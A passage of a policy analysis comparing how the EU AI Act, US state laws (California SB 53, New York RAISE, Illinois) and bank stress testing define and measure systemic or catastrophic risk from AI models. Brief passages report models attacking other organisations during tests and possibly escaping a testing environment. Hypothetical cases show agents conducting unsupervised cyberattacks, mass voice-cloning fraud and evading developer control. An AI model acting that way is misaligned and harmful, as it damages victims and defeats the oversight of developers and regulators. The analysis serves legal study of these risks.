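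The Act's definition is better suited to risk from a single model than to a market crash in which trading programs from five companies all sell at once, although none would be dangerous alone.

AI regulators also lack an agreed system to protect. A supervisor can compare a bank's losses with its capital to work out whether it will survive. Public trust in elections has no equivalent of capital, and Palumbo finds no accepted theory of how digital technology damages society as an interconnected whole. The historical record is also short. Researchers could test measures of financial risk on eight banking panics between 1866 and 1933, but Carey describes the systemic risks of general-purpose AI as largely speculative.

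However, financial law also leaves key terms undefined. The EU's definition of systemic risk in finance doesn't explain what a disruption is, and the American statute doesn't define a threat to financial stability, although Hacker and colleagues credit financial regulation with "precise technical definitions". Financial regulators have an advantage mainly because they have balance sheets, a common unit of measurement and past failures to study.

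The analogy remains useful for understanding common exposure, which banks create when they hold the same securities. Suppose that three hospitals in a city each use a different program to sort emergency patients, and that each program fails independently on one day in a hundred. All three fail together on about one day in a million. If the hospitals switch to products based on the same model, and those products fail only when the model does, all three could fail together on one day in a hundred. A manager who looks at one hospital would see no difference, because its program fails as often as before, but patients have nowhere else to go when all three fail.

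The financial idea of a negative externality applies too. If the model fails, its provider may lose some customers, but patients bear most of the harm. The provider will therefore tend to spend less on preventing failures than is best for the city.

In the hospital example, the danger depends on how many hospitals use the same model, not on how advanced it is. A model that helps with biological weapons could be dangerous with only one skilled user, even if nobody else depends on it. For that danger, a law on explosives or poisons is a closer comparison than banking law. Article 3(65) covers both dangers under the term "systemic risk", but it requires the risk to be specific to frontier capabilities, so it fits the weapons risk better than the hospital risk.

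## How does the EU decide which AI models carry systemic risk?

The AI Act starts with the amount of computation used to train a model, which a provider can calculate in advance to plan for the extra duties that systemic risk brings. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is hard to apply that early because it depends on high-impact capabilities, and nobody fully knows what a model can do until people use it. Both the provider and the Commission can then dispute the conclusion drawn from the amount of computation.

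### The threshold and the duty to notify

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists the Act's two grounds for classifying a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk. The first is that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.

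The Act also refers to benchmarks and other technical tools for judging capabilities, but leaves the Commission to specify them in further legislation. Until then, a developer training its own model has to notify the Commission only on the basis of how much computation the training uses, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

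The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total they will use before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep track of the total during training. If a provider fails to report a model, the Commission can designate it as carrying systemic risk and fine the provider.

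With its notification, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. It must supply evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results. A company would have a good case if it used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a training run that went badly and produced a model far behind the leaders on every test. Excellent safeguards would not help a company with a leading model, because the Commission rejects the argument that safeguards remove a model from the systemic-risk class. The extra duties exist to make providers assess and reduce the risk, so a provider can't use its safeguards to avoid them.

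The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

### Designation and Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate anything. To decide, it must consider seven criteria, which appear on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* page:

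- the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts as it learns;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used for training, or a substitute such as its cost, duration or energy use;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each type;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
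- its reach in the internal market;
- the number of registered end users.

One of the annex's seven criteria is whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market. The annex presumes that it does once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission still has to weigh all seven criteria, so this figure is not a second threshold. The criteria have no fixed weights, like the ten factors for designating American financial companies.

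Under the criteria on users, a model with modest capabilities could be classed as carrying systemic risk if thousands of hospitals depended on it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach or through scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out longer tasks. Recital 111 of the Act also treats reach as an alternative to high capabilities. But Article 3(65) requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so Hacker and colleagues think that Annex XIII remains tied to the most advanced models. A provider whose model was designated mainly for its number of customers could make the same argument in court.

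| | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Designation under Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The provider, by notifying | The Commission, sometimes after an alert |
| When the extra duties begin | When the model meets the condition | When the provider learns of the decision |
| How the provider can object | With arguments sent with the notification | By asking for reassessment after six months, with new reasons |

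### Estimating the computation

For most large language models, a provider can estimate training computation from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*P* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

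The guidelines include an unnamed language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about a twenty-seventh of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, is on the other side. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

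That is nearly four times the threshold. Llama was trained on less than half as much text as the small model, but each token required 238 times as much computation.

A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. 10,000 of them running at half that speed would cross the threshold in a little over three weeks.

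The Commission accepts compute estimates with a margin of error of 30 percent. A provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵ and exceeded the threshold without knowing it. This margin matters only for models near the threshold, and the Commission can still examine those individually.

### What the guidelines count

The rule of six covers ordinary training, but developers also use computation to produce training data and to improve a model afterwards. The European Commission counts any computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

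| Included in the total | Left out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model from which this one learns by distillation |
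| | Research that helps only through what people learn from it |

Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model, then 4 × 10²⁴ to generate its answers and train a small model to copy them. Under this exception, only the 4 × 10²⁴ counts towards the small model's total, though the small model owes much of its ability to the large one. The exception is practical because a company that distils somebody else's model may not know how much computation was used to train that model. But the exception also lets developers keep a capable model below the threshold.

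The Commission treats everything a provider builds from the same main training run as one model, before and after release, so releasing a new version doesn't restart the compute count. If a provider uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on that run and 3 × 10²⁴ on improvements in the year after release, the model passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when it is already on the market.

As a guide, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if its changes take more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. A new model made from one with systemic risk also counts as having systemic risk, so the company takes on the extra duties.

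The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach the one-third limit. It chose a relative limit because the same change takes more computation in a larger model. However, some dangerous changes take very little computation. Training Llama 3.1 on another 10 million tokens to make it answer questions it had refused would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the computation used to train the original model. The one-third rule is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat a small modification as significant, but a company relying on the one-third rule would not expect that.

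### Computation as a proxy

When negotiators agreed on the threshold at the end of 2023, only a handful of models exceeded it. By June 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30, and the number has almost certainly grown since. The exact count is uncertain because many developers keep their training computation secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. A fixed threshold covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper, just as the asset threshold for American banks covered more banks as they grew. The threshold is supposed to identify the "most advanced" models, but many of the models above it can no longer be among them.

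More efficient training causes the opposite problem. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability each year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2024 could be matched in 2027 by one that took 5 × 10²⁴, which would fall below the threshold. The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same level of danger as training became more efficient, but raise it to cover only the leading models as their developers used more computation.

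The total also leaves out the computation used to run the model. Many recent models work through a problem in long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can pay for longer chains or more attempts. If a model finds a software flaw in one attempt out of five, ten independent attempts would find it about 89 percent of the time, with no change in training computation. Hacker and colleagues argue that advances in efficiency and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, had undermined the threshold before anyone enforced it. The guidelines count reinforcement learning when it changes the model's parameters, so the objection about reinforcement learning is weaker than the one about running the model.

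Computation also does not measure how much people depend on a model. Hacker and colleagues warn that the rule may miss small AI systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure while covering large models that are hardly used in anything important.

The main argument for using computation as a proxy is that a provider knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas, according to Recital 111, a model's full capabilities may be understood only after its release. Benchmarks come too late to warn a regulator of an upcoming large training run. They are also easier to manipulate, since a provider that wanted to avoid the rules could choose a test on which its model does badly or make little effort to get the best out of it. Reducing computation usually means accepting a weaker model, while a bank that sells derivatives in December to lower its systemic importance score makes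 no comparable sacrifice.

The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and the Act uses it only to create a presumption. That makes it a reasonable way to decide which providers must come forward. However, it is harder to correct the error of missing a dangerous model than that of including a harmless one. A provider whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has every reason to object and has the evidence to support its case. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the Commission or its panel has to find it, because the provider has no reason to volunteer. Computation is therefore defensible as a first filter only if the Commission uses its power to designate models.

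### ESM3

Even that power may not be enough for some models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

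Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the danger. Their legal argument does not depend on who is right, because the Act's extra duties include assessing the risk.

ESM3 falls well below 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would be classified as carrying systemic risk only if the Commission designated it. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs relevant to that decision. But the Commission can designate only a general-purpose model, and the Act does not explain whether a model that performs many tasks within biology is general enough. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count. ESM3 does not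 meet the guidelines' usual test, however, because it generates proteins, and the test requires the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, as well as more than 10²³ FLOP of training.

Qureshi and colleagues report that even the smallest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would satisfy the computation part of this test. That figure is probably for the 98-billion-parameter version. They list the smallest version at 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, for which the rule of six gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The model that anyone can download would then fail both parts of the test, and its computation would be less than a thousandth of the threshold for systemic risk.

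Lowering the threshold would therefore be a poor solution. Even a threshold of 10²² FLOP, which would cover a vast number of ordinary language models, would miss the smallest ESM3. The obstacle is the requirement that a model be general-purpose. The guidelines accept that, in exceptional cases, a model can fail the usual test and still be general-purpose. The Commission could apply this exception to ESM3 or rewrite the test. A court might disagree, since it could read the reference to biological sequences as meant for language models that can also handle them. To remove the doubt, legislators would have to explicitly include specialised biological models in the Act.

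### A standard that moves with the leaders

The Commission confirms in the guidelines that high-impact capabilities have no fixed level, so a general-purpose model can also avoid being classified as a systemic risk because other models have overtaken it. Suppose the best models score 60 on a test of hacking skill in 2025 and 90 in 2027. A new model that scores 70 in 2027 is better at hacking than any model that qualified in 2025, but its provider could argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities. Conversely, a harmless model could qualify, because some models would be the most advanced even if all of them were harmless.

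This makes the definition circular, because a model qualifies by comparison with the models that already qualify, whether or not anyone knows how much capability is dangerous. The fixed threshold limits the problem, since the model that scores 70 must still go through notification if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But when a provider tries to rebut the presumption, which is based on computation, the Commission judges the argument partly by how far the model exceeds the threshold. This is partly circular too, though the Commission also considers benchmark results and other evidence of capability.

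The moving standard has a sensible purpose, because new capabilities are most likely to appear first in the leading models. The Commission's 2024 questions and answers make this point by referring to "novel risks" from models that push the state of the art. This is a good reason to examine each new leading model closely, but a weaker one to stop examining models at a level that has already proved dangerous, especially since more people can usually obtain a capability once it is no longer new.

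The law is also unclear about whether a model keeps its systemic-risk status after newer models overtake it. If the Commission designated the model under Annex XIII, its provider can ask for reassessment every six months. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model qualified by crossing the threshold, because that provider has to submit its arguments with the notification. Older models may therefore keep their status while providers of newer, more capable models argue successfully for exemption.

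### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission appears not to have designated any model under Annex XIII by early December 2026, or to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. Without that list, outsiders can't tell which models providers have notified, or whether the Commission has released any of them after a rebuttal. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, though Hacker and colleagues say it is already under scrutiny for revision.

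The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act in 2026. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the service had passed that law's threshold for monthly users. The decision concerns the service and its reach, and does not classify any of the models behind ChatGPT under the AI Act.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. Another covered safety, security, outside evaluations and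 monitoring of models after release. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. The AI Office must therefore have a working view of which models belong to the class, though there is no public list.

The Commission asked companies including OpenAI and Anthropic for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. Inadequate safeguards can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

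The amount of computation alone does not determine whether the rules cover a model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission of a model before training begins, yet argue that the safety duties do not apply to it during testing. Under the guidelines, the Commission can counter this argument if an unreleased version comes from the same main training run as a model already on the market. The two are then legally one model, and the provider must assess and reduce its risks throughout development. The provider of an entirely new model would have a stronger argument, even if that model were more capable.

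## Do American AI laws avoid the problem by naming harms?

Three American states regulate developers of advanced AI without asking whether a risk is systemic. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to plan for "catastrophic risk", which it defines by the number of people hurt or the value of property lost, and by a short list of causes. New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same definition. A figure for deaths or damage seems easier to apply than the EU's broad definition, because nobody has to decide what the system is or when it has broken down.

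### The definition of catastrophic risk

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a harm that meets three conditions:

- It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.
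- It arises from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evades the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by both the amount of harm and its cause, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the amounts and causes as if any one of them were enough. Under the statute, a model that escapes its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if harm on the specified scale could follow.

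The law also excludes risks from information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property.

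New York's original RAISE Act set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, which the Future of Privacy Forum considers a narrower standard than California's. A 5 percent chance of disaster can be foreseeable without being probable. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amended version became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026).

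The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same amounts of harm, single-incident condition, causes and exclusions as California's law. It adds that a large developer may argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same amounts, single-incident condition and causes. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

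| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage to or loss of property | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue of a "large" developer | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
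| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Levi and colleagues call the state laws an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model. The laws' definitions fit the common model, but the duties they impose differ, as with the Illinois audit.

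### Who the laws cover

The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Meta's Llama 3.1 is well above the European threshold but reaches only 38 percent of the American one. As in the EU, computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the total.

A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments. The civil penalties in the California and New York laws apply only to large developers.

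Revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork than to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with $10 billion from investors and $50 million in sales could train one of the most capable models in the world and still have to publish little more than its release date, languages and intended uses. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. They also made the whistleblower rules broader, so that an employee of a frontier developer can report a catastrophic risk from a general model below the computing threshold.

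These thresholds have a clear advantage over the European arrangement because a company can tell whether the law covers it without deciding whether its model is dangerous or how it compares with the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues recommended that the EU separate these questions in the same way.

Keeping the thresholds up to date is harder. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature each year, and it reviews the thresholds for coverage, not the amounts of harm. Those amounts will stay fixed unless legislators change them. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $740 million in today's money, so the law will gradually cover smaller disasters.

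### Three invented cases

Suppose a criminal gives an AI agent a one-line instruction and leaves it to work. The agent breaks into a company that supplies software to hospitals and destroys records and equipment worth $3 billion. The risk of such an attack counts as catastrophic because the attack is a single incident, the damage exceeds the threshold, and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight are among the listed harms.

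Now suppose that a gang of hackers chooses the targets, directs the attack and uses the same model to write the code. The damage is again $3 billion, but the case no longer counts, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only what a model does without meaningful oversight. The clause on weapons has no such limit, so it covers expert help to a human poisoner. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the July 2025 draft, which treated the two kinds of help alike by covering a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final wording is also hard to apply when a person approves every step the agent proposes without understanding any of them. A court would have to decide whether that oversight was meaningful.

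The second case has the same total loss, divided among many victims. Over a year, a model working without supervision imitates the voices of relatives in trouble and persuades 200,000 people to send an average of $15,000 each. Theft by false pretense is on the list, and the losses come to $3 billion, but they probably do not arise from a single incident. The July draft would have fit this case better because it referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators removed the last two terms, and a judge looking at this history could conclude that they meant to exclude long campaigns. None of the three laws defines a single incident, so if one agent, launched once, robbed all 200,000 people in a weekend, a lawyer could still argue that this was a single incident.

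In the third case, convincing false reports and images become so common over ten years that many people stop believing official health warnings and election results. This fails every part of the test. It has no specific date and involves none of the listed acts. Even if distrust of vaccines led to an outbreak that killed 500 people, the death toll alone would not meet the test. EU law is much more open to such a case because its definition includes effects on society as a whole.

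| Case | More than 50 people or $1 billion? | Single incident? | Listed cause? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by an unsupervised agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same attack, directed by people | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 200,000 frauds by an unsupervised model | Yes, in total | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Slow loss of trust in public information | Hard to measure | No | No | No |

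The last omission was deliberate, or at least informed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the nearly final bill in September 2025 and quoted a warning from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that persuasive AI could "erode consensus reality". The committee included this danger as background, then summarised a definition that leaves it out.

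### Judging the risk in advance

Naming harms adds the most certainty once the harm has happened. Investigators can count the dead and injured and check whether the total exceeds 50. Damage is harder to add up, since a hospital's lost income while its computers are down may or may not be a loss of "property", but nobody has to argue about whether $3 billion in ruined equipment amounts to the breakdown of a system.

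A developer has to predict the harm, and the figures in the definition are little help in doing so. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The number of deaths is far above the threshold, but the law sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material". FSOC faced the same problem when it designated MetLife without estimating how likely the company was to fail.

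"Materially contribute" is no easier to apply. In the earlier example of a biological weapon, an older model raised a group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, and the newest raised it to 3 in 1,000. About one in eleven successful attacks made with the older model would therefore have failed without it, compared with two in three for the newest. The newest model's contribution is surely material, but the older model's could be argued either way.

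The exclusion for public information also requires judgement. The Assembly committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots to look for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Within an hour they had four candidates and advice on how to obtain them. A developer could argue that each fact was already in a library. Critics could reply that a beginner would not find the facts put together there, so the combined advice is not available in a "substantially similar form".

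The laws leave these judgements to the developers. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the thresholds need not agree. One company might act when a model can guide a trained biologist, and a more cautious one when it can save that biologist a few weeks, and both would comply. Large developers can face penalties for breaking their own frameworks, and the more cautious company has made more commitments that it could break. The audit in Illinois checks whether the company complied with the law's requirements, not whether its thresholds were sensible.

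This matters less than it did in the MetLife case, which is partly why the definition causes less trouble. No official in California has to find that a model is catastrophically risky. The definition mainly determines what developers' published plans must cover, so a dispute over its meaning would reach a court only indirectly, for example if the attorney general accused a company of making misleading statements about the risk.

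### Large harms and systemic harms

A definition based on the amount of harm also covers different events than a definition of systemic risk does. If a model acting alone stole $1.2 billion from one bank and nobody else lost anything, the theft would count as catastrophic, but like the collapse of Barings, it would not be systemic.

The reverse error, leaving out a systemic failure, is more serious. If three hospitals relied on the same model to sort emergency patients and it stopped working, 60 patients could die. That would be a single incident with more than 50 deaths, but the definition would not cover it, because the model would not have helped to make a weapon, committed any of the listed crimes or escaped anyone's control. In September the committee itself warned that widespread use of a few models could leave health care and finance vulnerable to "systemic failures".

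A market crash mostly falls outside the definition too, because losses on shares do not count. This exclusion is reasonable because a successful new product can reduce a competitor's market value by billions without harming the public. But it also leaves out one of the main ways trading programs could do damage if they all sold at once.

The laws can cover contagion without defining it, provided the original cause is on their list. An unsupervised cyberattack on one power company might black out a region and ruin goods in thousands of warehouses. Because the damage arises from one incident, a developer would add it all up, however many companies it passed through.

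### Reasons and objections

California's SB 53 grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster, but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He then appointed a group of experts, whose 2025 report emphasised hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The three kinds of cause in SB 53 closely match those dangers.

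The committee's July analysis presents the choice as an "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Acting early on weak evidence may be useless or unnecessary, while waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to act. The legislators responded by requiring disclosure instead of particular safeguards, and only from the best-resourced companies. They noted in their findings that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently.

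According to the committee, critics of regulation thought the evidence was still too thin and feared that early rules would hold back innovation. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while the AI developer Anthropic supported it. By September, legislators had responded to the opposition's concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropping outside audits, adding the exclusions and narrowing several definitions. Some of the gaps in the definition therefore result from concessions made to pass the bill. However, legislators also widened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

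Other critics thought SB 53 too weak. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, in *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*, called it a "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration objects to any state law that regulates AI developers. That objection is about who should make the rules, so it applies equally to a law with a broad definition.

A defender of the narrow list can point out that other laws deal with other harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state laws and proposals on AI concern bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers. This is a fair answer for the 200,000 frauds, since fraud is already a crime and the police can investigate it whether or not it counts as catastrophic. The answer is weaker for the hospital outage, where each hospital may have bought a reliable product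 without anyone breaking a law.

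## Can scenarios and stress tests work without an agreed definition?

American state laws leave AI developers to judge in advance whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe. Bank supervisors have a similar problem with recessions, and they deal with it partly by using stress tests to calculate how banks would fare in a specified bad scenario. Nobody has to decide whether the scenario is systemic, so a supervisor and a bank can disagree about what systemic risk means and still work out how much the bank would lose if house prices fell by 30 percent.

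### From scenario to remaining capital

The Federal Reserve tests the largest American banks every year and somewhat smaller ones every other year. The banks supply data on their finances, and the Fed supplies the scenario and the models (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by 30 percent and share prices by 58 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026).

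The models turn the scenario into a loss rate for each type of loan. An invented bank with $140 billion of loans might look like this, using average loss rates from the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026):

| Type of loan | Amount | Loss rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | $20 billion | 17.1% | $3.42 billion |
| Business loans | $40 billion | 9.0% | $3.60 billion |
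| Mortgages | $80 billion | 1.5% | $1.20 billion |
| Total | $140 billion | | $8.22 billion |

The bank starts with $12 billion of capital and has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 12 percent. Over the nine quarters of the test, it earns $5 billion before loan losses. Ignoring taxes and dividends, this leaves:

(12 + 5 − 8.22) / 100 ≈ 8.8%

The legal minimum is 4.5 percent, so the bank passes. The Fed normally uses the fall of 3.2 percentage points to set how much capital the bank must hold above the minimum.

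In the 2026 test, the 32 banks had $708 billion in hypothetical losses, and their combined ratio fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent. Their revenue roughly covered the losses over the whole period, but more of the losses came early.

The Fed mostly calculates each bank's losses separately. It makes banks with large trading businesses assume that a major trading partner defaults, but it does not model what happens when several banks sell the same bonds or stop lending to one another, as in Whelan's examples. A bank can therefore pass the stress test even if other banks' reactions would ruin it.

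### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test starts with a bank's failure and works back to what could cause it. British regulators have required banks to run these tests since 2010.

The invented bank reaches the 4.5 percent minimum if it loses $12.5 billion on its loans, about one and a half times the loss in the scenario. If its other losses stayed the same, that would take a loss rate of about 20 percent on business loans or 38 percent on credit cards. The credit card rate seems far-fetched, but the business loan rate might not if the bank has lent mostly to one industry, so the managers know which loans to examine.

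A bank can also fail by running out of cash, and the calculation of loan losses would not show this. If managers at Silicon Valley Bank had asked what could drain the bank's cash in two days, they would have had to consider its uninsured depositors, whatever they expected interest rates to do.

The method requires a definition of failure, but not probabilities or a definition of systemic risk. Failure is fairly easy to define for a bank, but defining it for a financial system raises the old question of what counts as a breakdown. Managers may also choose a cause, such as every large borrower defaulting at once, that is so unlikely that nobody expects them to prepare for it.

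### The American tests of 2009

In early 2009, investors doubted that the largest American banks could survive the recession. Barr (2025) recalls from his time at the Treasury, in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, that officials first used stress tests "in the heat of battle" to restore confidence.

Supervisors tested the 19 largest banking groups against a deeper recession than most forecasters expected. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimated that the groups would lose about $600 billion over two years in such a recession. It assumed losses of 9.1 percent on their loans, more than American commercial banks had lost in any two years since 1921. Ten of the 19 needed more capital, $185 billion in total. Some had already sold assets, restructured their capital or earned more than the scenario assumed, which reduced the need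 to $75 billion. The supervisors published the result for each bank, although they normally kept such findings secret.

Nine of the ten banks raised the money from private investors, according to the GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010). The exception was the car lender GMAC, which got capital from the Treasury. GAO also compared actual losses in 2009 with half of the two-year projections:

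| Type of loan | Half of the two-year projection | Actual loss rate in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 3.5–4.25% | 1.9% |
| Commercial property | 4.5–6% | 2.3% |
| Business loans | 2.5–4% | 2.5% |
| Credit cards | 9–10% | 10.1% |

The comparison is rough, because losses rarely spread evenly over two years and the scenario was not a forecast. But it suggests that the supervisors were not lenient with the banks, despite the fears of some critics who had called the scenario too mild.

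It is harder to tell how much of the recovery in confidence came from the test, because the Treasury had promised capital to any tested bank that could not raise its own. A bad result would therefore lead to new capital rather than failure. Some observers told GAO that publishing weak results without such a promise could set off runs. The episode is good evidence that a credible scenario can work when backed by public money, but weaker evidence that it can work alone.

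### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

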